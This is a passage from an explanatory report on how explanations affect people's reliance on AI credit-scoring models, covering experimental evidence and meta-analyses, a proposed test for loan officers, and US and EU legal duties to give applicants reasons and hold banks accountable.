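An officer might say in a survey that she distrusts the model, but still follow its recommendation on every application because she has forty to finish that day. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 57 studies, warns that behaviour can vary independently of stated confidence.

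The aim is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Acceptance alone is a poor substitute. Suppose people decide 100 yes-or-no cases with help from a system that is right in 80 of them. Because each case has only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong output gives the right decision.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
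|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong outputs accepted, out of 20 | 10 | 17 |
| All outputs accepted | 80 | 93 |
| Correct final decisions | 70 + 10 = 80 | 76 + 3 = 79 |

With explanations, people reject fewer correct outputs but accept many more wrong ones. They accept 13 more outputs overall but make one fewer correct decision. If a survey also showed more trust, the bank could easily mistake these explanations for a success.

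Accuracy can mislead too. It is

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × (1 − w)

Here r is the share of outputs that are right, a is the share of right outputs that people accept, and w is the share of wrong outputs that they accept. With explanations, accuracy is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.79. If the system were right 95% of the time and a and w stayed the same, accuracy would be about 86% without explanations and 91% with them. But people with explanations would still accept 85% of the wrong outputs. They would be following the system more and checking it less, and the system alone would be more accurate. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, warn that people can perform well merely by complying with an accurate system. A study therefore needs to report a and w separately.

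From 729 search results, Raees and Papangelis selected 22 studies that met their criteria and measured appropriate reliance objectively. Explanations and other methods meant to improve appropriate reliance had a positive effect in seven of these studies, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six.

Evidence that explanations raise trust is easier to find. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, counted 33 assessments of clinicians' trust or confidence, 24 of which reported an increase. People also strongly prefer some explanations to others. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), participants found a language model's written explanations of why software had flagged a review as fake much more satisfying than highlighted words (Cohen's d = 1.27, where 0.8 is conventionally large). The bank can't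 tell from either result whether people became better at spotting wrong outputs. It can't tell from a correlation between explainability and trust either, because the correlation would look the same whether or not the system deserved the extra trust.

### A visible formula and an apartment with three bathrooms

A legible model may be safer if seeing the whole formula helps its user catch mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, using four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated New York City apartment prices with a model's help.

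The first experiment had 1,250 participants. One group had no model. The others had a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and they saw either its formula, with the amount each fact added to the price, or only its prediction. For the ordinary apartments, every model gave the same prediction when rounded to the nearest $100,000, so any difference between the groups that had a model came from how the researchers presented it.

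People who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. They also rated their confidence in the model 0.25 points higher on a five-point scale than people who saw only the eight-fact model's predictions. But the two groups followed their models' predictions equally closely. On ordinary apartments, people would on average have done better by accepting the model's price unchanged.

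The last apartment was invented, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Both models added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they priced it far too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The same thing happened in a second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices scaled down to typical US levels.

The researchers suspected that the formula gave people too much to look at, so they missed what was odd about the apartment. In the fourth experiment, some participants also saw a note pointing out apartments with unusual features, and the difference between people who saw the formula and people who didn't essentially disappeared.

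The bank still has good reasons to choose an interpretable model, but it can't assume that an officer will catch errors just because the formula is on the screen. A short warning such as "this applicant's income is unusually low for her occupation" may be more useful to the officer than a list of twelve weights.

### Explanations that persuade whether the system is right or wrong

By 2020, several studies had reported that people made more accurate decisions when an AI explained its recommendations. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that in every such study they tabulated, the AI alone was more accurate than people working either alone or with the AI. In one task, people alone were right 65% of the time, people with the AI 73%, and the AI alone 75%. An explanation would therefore have seemed helpful even if it only persuaded people to agree with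 the AI.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which people and AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone in the comparison groups saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. This was usually highlighted words for the reviews, and it was a short written argument for the logic questions.

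On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw highlights for the recommended answer reached 88%, which was not a significant difference. The researchers found no significant benefit from explanations on the other tasks either.

The averages hid two opposite effects. On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong, possibly because people found most of the AI's mistakes there easy to spot.

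People can find an AI's help more useful when it includes explanations, even if their accuracy doesn't measurably improve. On the logic questions, one group saw only the AI's confidence, while another saw explanations that also argued for the second-best answer when the AI was unsure. In the first group, 45% called the AI's help useful, compared with 63% in the second, but the two groups' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.87).

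Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability* that people expect an AI to decide as they would, and interpret its explanation by comparing it with the one they would give. This is a possible reason why explanations can be so persuasive. Predictions based on the theory correlated strongly (0.86) with people's guesses about how an AI had classified pictures. If loan officers interpret explanations this way, an officer who already thinks that missed payments matter will see them listed in the explanation and assume that the model is reasoning sensibly, and she may not check whether the missed payments are this applicant's.

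### Clinicians and a biased model

Professionals might be harder to mislead than online workers judging beer reviews. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Each clinician reviewed nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and estimated the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The Hospitalist reports that the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without.

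According to Healthcare Dive, predictions from an ordinary model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points over their baseline, or by 4.4 points when the predictions came with an explanation. The researchers also deliberately biased some models, for instance towards a particular diagnosis in patients over 80. Predictions from these models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without an explanation and by 9.1 points with one, but the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

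The explanations marked the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. For the biased models, these included irrelevant signs such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan. The marks could have shown clinicians that the model was biased, but clinicians who saw them did not recover the lost accuracy. Jabbour thinks a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies about the model.

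*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* reports a smaller clinical experiment with software that suggests genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. It also looked separately at cases where the software was right and cases where it was wrong. When the software was wrong, clinicians' scores fell by 0.213 with the prediction alone and by 0.205 with an explanation added. The explanation gave almost no protection against the software's errors, although the study is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

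Experience helps people resist wrong AI suggestions, but not enough to make checking unnecessary. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. The bank's senior officers may therefore need testing as much as its new ones.

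### What the experiments show when combined

Meta-analyses combine the results of many experiments. They often put results from different tasks on one scale using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. In October 2026, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for generative AI, such as language models, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. Neither analysis was mainly about explanations. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) covers them directly, using 27 articles on classification tasks.

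| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues, mostly older AI | People with AI against people alone | 0.64 |
| | People with AI against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| Vaccaro and colleagues, generative AI | People with AI against people alone | 0.53 |
| | People with AI against whichever was better alone | −0.35 |
| Haag | AI with explanations against no help | 0.52 |
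| | AI with explanations against AI without them | 0.09 |

The last two rows show how much the measured gain depends on the comparison. A supplier that tests its model with explanations against unaided officers might report a large gain that came almost entirely from the predictions rather than the explanations. If the accuracy of individual officers typically varied by 10 percentage points, a g of 0.09 would mean about one more correct decision in every 100.

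Even this may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, considering, for example, whether the researchers had clearly assigned people to groups at random. The effect was 0.28 in the studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The effects of attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases did not differ significantly, so the bank can't solve the problem simply by switching to another type of explanation.

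In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of explanations on how well people and AI worked together. But in their 2026 analysis, experiments in which the AI explained itself showed larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). Language models may give more useful explanations than highlighted words do, but this result can't establish that, because the analysis compared different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better models or easier tasks. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory. AI agents also did most of the searching and data extraction, with only small checks by the researchers. The result is relevant to the bank's letter-writing model but not directly to its scoring model, because the 2026 analysis excluded simple predictive models.

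Results depend more consistently on whether the people or the AI are better at the task to begin with. In the 2024 analysis, people working with AI did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People classifying bird pictures were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with the AI. People judging hotel reviews were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with the AI, which was still less than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, teaching officers to assess applications may help them catch wrong scores more than a better explanation would.

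### When explanations made checking easier

In some experiments, explanations reduced over-reliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong outputs. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. They expected people to weigh the effort of checking the AI's answer against the benefit of being right. On hard mazes, explanations that made the answer easier to check reduced over-reliance. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced it.

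This account fits other positive results. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), experts performed better on visual inspection tasks when they were given heatmaps. A heatmap marks the part of the image that influenced the AI, and an inspector who knows what a defect looks like can quickly check that part. The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study also had marked images, but they needed to realise that the marked areas were irrelevant to the diagnosis.

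Explanations may also prompt people to question their own judgement. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* reports that explanations led people to monitor their own thinking and so make fewer mistakes in understanding radiology reports, even when the AI's recommendation was wrong.

The bank can apply this to its score screen. An officer can't check "Payment history: +25 points", but if the screen shows "Two missed payments on a credit card ending in 4417, opened in Ohio", she can see within seconds that the applicant has never lived in Ohio. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) offers some support for explanations of this kind. It examined 57 features of AI systems' explanations to quiz players, including length and readability. Citing evidence from the question was among the best predictors both of whether the AI was right and of whether players chose its answer.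 A feature that predicted only players' choices would make explanations persuasive without making them informative.

Making a score easier to check won't help when the file contains nothing that would reveal the error. If the model wrongly treats a recent change of address as a sign of default, the loan officer can confirm from the file that the applicant moved in March, but not whether moving predicts default. The officer will probably trust the score more anyway.

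### A test the bank could run

The bank should first test whether its explanations match the model, because an experiment on officers can't show whether they do. It can then test the explanations on the people who will use them.

1. **Define a wrong output.** A refusal isn't a mistake merely because the applicant would have repaid, since most applicants who score 45% would. The bank could instead count a score as wrong if correcting a fault would move it across the 30% cut-off.
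2. **Prepare the cases.** The bank could take 40 past applications and plant a fault in ten of them, such as someone else's missed payments, a monthly income entered as a yearly one, or a large debt left out. Some faults should raise the score and others should lower it. The file should contain whatever evidence an officer would normally have.
3. **Recruit the intended users.** Of Raees and Papangelis's 22 studies, 20 used novices. The bank needs its own loan officers, working at their usual speed.
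4. **Compare against the prediction alone.** The bank should assign officers at random to see either the score and the cut-off, or the same screen with the explanation added. Each officer should be in only one group, since what she learns from the explanations could affect her later decisions without them.
5. **Record decisions.** The main results are the shares of right and wrong scores that officers accept, followed by their accuracy and the time they take. The bank can also ask what they think of the explanations, but should report the answers separately.
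6. **Set the pass mark in advance.** For example, the bank might require officers with explanations to accept fewer wrong scores without rejecting more right ones.

A test of explanations is almost worthless if it leaves out wrong outputs, because an explanation that persuaded people to agree with everything would get a perfect score. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but the researchers acknowledge that they tested only correct advice.

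The comparison with the prediction alone is just as important. In one study that the medical imaging review covers, neurosurgeons' accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and an explanation. The explanation accounted for only 0.8 points of the six-point gain, and that 0.8-point difference was not statistically significant.

Planting a fault in every fourth file gives officers far more wrong scores than they would meet in practice, so explanations can raise accuracy in the test but lower it in real use. Suppose officers accept 90% of right scores and 50% of wrong ones without explanations, and 88% and 35% with them. In the test, where a quarter of the scores are wrong, explanations raise accuracy from 80% to about 82%. If only 2% of scores are wrong in practice and officers behave the same way, accuracy falls from about 89% to 88%, because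 the additional right scores they reject outnumber the additional wrong ones they catch. The bank can use the accuracy formula to recalculate its results for the fault rate it expects. It should also count the cost of each kind of mistake, since a default costs it more than refusing someone who would have repaid.

The test also needs enough officers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 35% in the share of wrong scores that officers accept, the bank needs about 170 decisions on wrong scores in each group. If each officer makes ten of these decisions, each group needs at least 17 officers, and in practice more, because decisions by the same officer tend to be similar. A bank with a dozen officers could run the test jointly with other customers of the same supplier.

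Most studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed asked people to decide before and after seeing the AI's advice, which shows whose minds the advice changed. But deciding first can also change behaviour. When Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate every price before they saw the model, those who could see its formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. The bank's test should therefore ask officers to decide first only if they will also do so in their daily work. If deciding first helps, the bank could require it with or without explanations.

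A third group could see deliberately false explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a version in which researchers shuffled the contributions of different facts about a patient without telling the doctors. If the bank's officers accept scores just as readily when the listed reasons belong to another applicant, they are probably not using the reasons to check the scores. The bank should use false explanations only on test cases and tell the officers afterwards.

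An explanation that fails the test may still be worth keeping, for instance if it helps the engineer find faults. But the bank then has no grounds for telling an assessor that its officers will catch wrong scores because they can see the reasons. It needs another safeguard, such as an automatic check for credit accounts that don't match the applicant's address history.

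## Giving reasons to the person affected

A loan officer can ask the engineer about a score, but a rejected applicant usually has only the bank's letter. US and EU law both set a minimum for what the bank must tell her. US law focuses on which factors led to the refusal, while EU law also requires that she be able to understand how those factors affected the decision.

### Principal reasons under Regulation B

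The Equal Credit Opportunity Act applies to refusals of credit whether or not the lender uses AI. Under Regulation B, the lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses her, it must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes official commentary on this rule in *Comment for 1002.9*.

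The bank must disclose every principal reason, and each must accurately describe a factor that the bank actually considered or scored. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, the bank must give a rationale, not just a justification. If she failed the model's assessment because of missed payments, the bank can't cite its policy on debt instead, because the reasons must come from the part of the process that she failed.

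The rule doesn't require the bank to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so the bank may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It must disclose a factor even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons, but says more than four are unlikely to help. In NIST's terms, Regulation B requires enough explainability to trace a refusal to its main factors, but very little interpretability.

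*Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, from the trade association America's Credit Unions, quotes the part of the regulation that makes two common explanations insufficient: the lender's internal standards and a failure to reach a qualifying score.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) also requires the bank to tell the applicant if it relied on outside information, such as a credit report. If it used a credit score, it must disclose the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one is the number of recent inquiries about her. The bank must still give its reasons for the refusal, because the factors that lowered her credit score may not be the reasons it refused her.

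### Choosing which reasons to list

The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick reasons from a scoring system. In both, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with an average and reports the factors on which she scored furthest below it. The first method uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or just above the passing mark, and the second uses the average for all applicants. The lender may use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

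The choice of average has the same effect as the choice of reference applicant in a Shapley calculation. In the four-number model, the approved applicants closest to the cut-off have high debt but no late payments. A bank that compared the applicant only with them would leave debt out of the letter, even though she would have been approved without the high debt. Since the bank may not omit a principal reason, listing both debt and late payments is safer. The bank should also record why it considers its method similar enough to the two in the commentary. Those methods assume that each factor earns its own points, but much of this applicant's risk arises only from the combination of high debt and late payments.

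### Which CFPB guidance still stands

The CFPB warned lenders in circulars from 2022 and 2023 that complex algorithms did not change their duty to send a proper notice, according to Law360's *3 ways to limit risks of black box AI in financial services*. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists Circular 2022-03, on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03, on the use of sample forms, as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

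The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act, Regulation B and the official commentary, which remain in effect although the two circulars do not. None of the three makes an exception for a lender that can't understand its own model. If the bank's compliance file cites the circulars, it should cite the regulation and commentary instead.

### What bank examiners look for

In April 2026, the OCC and two other federal agencies replaced their guidance on managing model risk. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, announced the change and rescinded several older documents, including 1997 guidance on credit scoring. The new guidance excludes simple arithmetic and generative AI, but a formula fitted statistically to past loans probably counts as a model, even if it is short. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in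 assets.

The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* mentions interpretability only once, suggesting that interpretability measures may be more practical for some models than evaluating their theoretical construction. It also recommends adequate documentation and an inventory with enough information to understand each model's risks. Even when a vendor keeps its code secret, the bank should understand the model's design, development data and performance.

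All of this could help the bank work out its reasons, but the guidance does not cover what to tell applicants. Ignoring the guidance will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism, although the agencies can still act on violations of law.

The language model that drafts the bank's letters comes under the OCC's November 2026 framework for examiners instead. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the framework creates no new expectations, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it.

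*OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, covers the framework's parts on explanation. A bank's legal obligations stay the same when it uses AI, but the AI's opacity may make an outcome harder to explain. A bank could consider explainability when it classifies the risk of an AI use. Before deployment, it may document what the system is for, which data it can access and when a person might have to review its work.

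The OCC suggests that banks may classify risk by the consequences of failure rather than by technical sophistication. Its example of a lower-risk use is a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. By contrast, the mistakes of a model that drafts refusal letters reach applicants and can put the bank in breach of Regulation B.

Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, thinks the framework is too weak. *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026) reports the group's complaint that the OCC did not address the risk of AI models rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason. The group wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI, and independent audits of lending models. Regulation B already gives applicants a right to reasons, so the audits would add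 more than the guarantee. An auditor with access to the model can tell whether the reasons in a letter are the ones that affected an applicant's score, which the applicant can't tell from the letter alone.

### The refused phone contract

The leading European case began when a mobile operator in Austria refused to let a customer, whom the court calls CK, take out or extend a phone contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated assessment by the credit assessment firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that she was not creditworthy enough. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a commentary on the case.

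The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the firm to provide this information. The firm challenged the order in court, arguing that it did not have to tell her anything more because of a trade secret.

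According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the firm had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, an Austrian court found that she could not understand from this how the firm had arrived at her score, and that the firm had infringed the GDPR. Equal weighting alone doesn't show whether a particular fact helped or hurt her.

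The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, refused to do so. The city considered that the firm had done enough, although the firm had given CK nothing further since the ruling. She went to court again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the firm should have to disclose. The expert listed four things:

- the personal data that the firm had used
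- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that the firm had assigned to CK for each factor
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert wanted the firm to add a list of the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. Such a list could expose other people's data, and the formula might be a trade secret. In February 2022, the Vienna court asked the CJEU what counts as meaningful information, and how to reconcile CK's right to it with protecting trade secrets and other people's data.

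Three years later, the CJEU answered that a firm in this position must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Simply handing over an algorithm is not concise or intelligible enough. Neither is a full description of every step, as the lawyer Thomas Helbing notes in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

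A formula would not be enough for the loan applicant. If the bank sent her one with 12 weights, she would still have to work out which inputs mattered and whether any was wrong. The Swiss data law site datenrecht.ch connects the ruling to her right under the GDPR to express her view and contest the decision. The information has to be good enough for her to use that right.

The firm can't withhold information simply by calling it a trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. If the firm believes that the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing rights and decides how much the person may see. The bank's contract with its supplier should therefore let the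 bank pass confidential details to an authority or court.

Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation, according to AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme. The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears in one of the law's introductory recitals, but not in the articles that set out the rights. The judgment confirms the right for automated decisions. The Vienna court then had to apply the ruling to CK's case.

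The relevant GDPR article covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing, but a bank can't easily avoid it by having an officer approve each refusal. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, under an earlier CJEU judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA, a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. If the bank's officers refuse everyone above 30%, the firm that calculates the score may owe the applicant an explanation, as Dun & Bradstreet did, even though it never dealt with her.

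### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds a right against the organisation that uses the system. RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making* reproduces the wording of Article 86. A person can use the right if all of these conditions are met:

- The deployer (here, the bank) took a decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output.
- The system is one of those listed in Annex III of the Act, which include systems for assessing people's creditworthiness.
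- The decision has legal effects on her or affects her to a similar degree.
- She considers that this harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the AI system played and of the main elements of the decision. The 30% cut-off is a main element of this refusal, so the bank would have to explain it even though the supplier's model produces only the 45%.

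Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, sets out the exceptions to the right to an explanation under Article 86. The right does not cover systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply or road traffic. EU or national law can restrict it. It also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right, so an applicant who can get the same explanation under the GDPR would use that law. Article 86 matters most when a person genuinely decides with the system's help, because it does not require the decision to be fully automated.

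The European Commission's *Article 86* shows the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026, which still includes the right. The Act's duties on high-risk credit systems start in December 2027, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the bank should get legal advice on whether applicants can already use it.

The table compares these duties with the four properties.

| Duty | What the applicant gets | Properties it draws on |
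|---|---|---|
| Regulation B | The principal factors behind the refusal | Explainability |
| FCRA | Notice that the bank used outside information; the credit score and its key factors | Transparency, some explainability |
| GDPR, right of access | An intelligible account of which data the firm used and how | Transparency, explainability, interpretability |
| GDPR, safeguards for automated decisions | A person who will review the decision, and a chance to contest it | Accountability |
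| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Transparency, explainability, interpretability |

### Two notices for the same refusal

Suppose the bank uses the four-number model, and the applicant's file contains both high debt and late payments. The first notice would fail.

> Thank you for applying for a personal loan. Unfortunately, you did not reach the qualifying score in our AI credit assessment. Our advanced model considers many factors, including information from your credit report. We made this decision in line with our internal lending standards.

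Under Regulation B, neither the missed score nor the internal standards count as a reason, even if every sentence in the letter is true. Mentioning the credit report meets a different duty. In the EU, the applicant would not learn which of her data the bank used or how, and attaching the model's table of four numbers would not be enough by itself. Because the letter doesn't mention late payments, she would have no way to notice that one of them was someone else's.

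The second notice could pass.

> We have refused your application for a personal loan. Our scoring model estimated a 45% chance that you would default within two years, and we refuse applications above 30%. The model used two facts about you, and both were principal reasons for the refusal. Your credit file shows two late payments on a credit card ending in 4417, and your debts of $26,000 are more than half of your yearly income of $48,000. The estimate would have been below our limit without the late payments (20%) or with debts of $24,000 or less (15%). We may use different rules for future applications. If any of these facts is wrong, or you disagree with our decision, you can write to the head of consumer lending, who can correct the facts and reverse the refusal.

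The two bullet points meet the requirements of Regulation B. The bank could legally make them shorter, but the card number and the amounts let the applicant check each fact against her own records. The letter does not rank the reasons or divide the 45% between them, because both would depend on the comparison group. It includes the 20% and 15% estimates to follow the CJEU's suggestion of showing how different data would affect the result, and the 30% limit because of Article 86. The last paragraph tells her whom to contact if she wants to contest the decision.

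This is only the core of a notice. A US bank would also have to add the FCRA disclosures and a standard paragraph on discrimination that names the federal agency responsible for enforcement. An EU notice for a model with 12 inputs would need to be longer, because the applicant should learn which other data the model used.

A well-worded notice can still be inaccurate. If the model never received the applicant's debts, the second notice would also breach Regulation B, and its specificity would make it more misleading than the first. Before sending it, the bank should rerun her application without the late payments, and again with lower debts, and check that the scores match those in the notice.

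### Do notices invite box-ticking?

A sceptic could object that duties like these produce paperwork instead of understanding. CustomsMobile's *Appendix C to Part 1002* describes Regulation B's ten sample forms, one of which lists common reasons for a lender to choose from. The lender need not say how or why a factor counted, so it could send thousands of people a letter that gives only "length of residence" as the reason. When explanation methods disagree, it could also pick the one that gives the least embarrassing reasons. Dun & Bradstreet's "equal weighting" was arguably an attempt to comply in form only, and CK needed years of litigation to challenge it.

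The reply is that even a short reason can help the applicant challenge the decision. It can reveal a mistake in her file, such as late payments that aren't hers, or a factor whose relevance she can dispute, such as a recent move. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

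The reply is convincing only for notices that are both true and specific. "Credit history" may be accurate and still leave the applicant searching through ten years of accounts. The sceptic is right that US law allows such vague reasons more often than it should. That is a reason to ask for more detail, not to abandon notices, because without one the applicant would not know where to look. Whether a complaint gets the refusal corrected depends on who receives it and what they can do.

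Repeated reasons are weak evidence of box-ticking. In the four-number model, only people with both high debt and late payments score above 30%, so every refusal letter would truthfully give the same two reasons. A more informative test is to take 50 letters and check, for each reason, whether the applicant could confirm it from her own records and whether her score changes when the assessor changes that fact in a copy of the system. If she couldn't confirm a reason, it is too vague to be much use to her. If her score stays the same after the assessor has tried several values, the bank should find out whether the factor affected the decision at all.

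## Making someone answerable for the outcome

An applicant who finds a mistake in her refusal letter still needs someone who has to deal with it. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens was writing about European government, where the forum might be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist.

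He breaks the definition into seven elements. The table applies them to the loan, with the bank as the actor and its regulator as the forum.

| Element | In the loan case | Do transparency and explanation supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| An actor and a forum | The bank and its regulator | No |
| An obligation | The bank has to answer, whether or not it wants to | No |
| Explaining and justifying | The bank accounts for the 45% and defends the 30% | Mostly, but the defence of the 30% is an argument about lending |
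| The actor's own conduct | Buying the model, setting the cut-off, sending the letter | Partly, if records show who did what |
| Questions | The regulator asks for test results that the bank didn't volunteer | No, but an explanation suggests what to ask |
| Judgement | The regulator finds the refusal wrong | No, this takes a standard to judge by |
| Possible consequences | The bank reverses the refusal, pays compensation or pays a fine | No |

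A description of the model on the bank's website supplies at most two of the seven elements in Bovens's definition of accountability. Bovens considers open information an important prerequisite for accountability, but not accountability itself, because no particular forum has to examine it. His definition also requires that consequences be possible, though they need not occur and can be informal, such as bad publicity.

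The actor has to be a person or an organisation. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and suggested to a tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, the tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to compensate him. It relied on a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and on the airline's actual policy, and did not need to know how the chatbot had produced the answer.

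### Five steps for the bank

The bank's first step is to name an owner for each decision. Two teams could easily blame each other for this refusal, since one maintains the model and the other set the cut-off. The bank could make the head of consumer lending answerable for every refusal, including those caused by a faulty score. She would need the authority to overrule the model and suspend it. An assessor can ask when she last used either power.

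The bank then has to keep logs from which someone else can reconstruct a decision. To test them, an assessor picks a refusal from 14 months ago and tries to reconstruct it without help from the people involved. The assessor needs the applicant's data as it stood that day (her credit file will have changed since), the model version, the cut-off, what the officer saw and did, and the letter. Running the stored version on the stored data should give 45% again. Somebody outside the lending team should hold the logs so that the team can't alter them after a complaint.

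Outsiders also need enough access to audit the system. Auditors who see only the cases the bank selects can't say much about the rest, so they should choose the sample themselves and submit invented applications. The board or the regulator should appoint the auditors, because a lending department that can dismiss its auditors is not really answerable to them.

Appeals should go to a reviewer who didn't make the original decision and who can question the rule as well as how it was applied. Rechecking that a number exceeds the rule's threshold isn't enough. If an appeal uncovers a fault, such as credit accounts matched to the wrong people, the bank should look for other applicants affected by it, because most of them will never have complained.

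Finally, the bank needs to face consequences for its mistakes. Suppose it pays $500 to anyone it wrongly refuses who complains. If only one in ten complains, each wrongful refusal costs the bank an average of $50, so it has little financial reason to spend more than that on preventing one. Finding and paying the other nine would raise the average to $500.

### When the bank bought the model

None of this changes if the model came from a vendor, as far as the applicant is concerned. The bank chose the model and refused her. But it can't carry out the steps without the vendor's cooperation, which it should secure before signing. The contract could require the vendor to:

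- name someone who must answer the bank's questions within ten working days
- keep every version of the model in working order for as long as the bank keeps its logs, with a copy held by a third party in case the vendor goes out of business
- let the bank's auditor test the model and inspect the data behind it
- correct faults by a deadline, and tell the bank about faults that other customers find
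- repay the bank for compensation that results from the vendor's mistakes.

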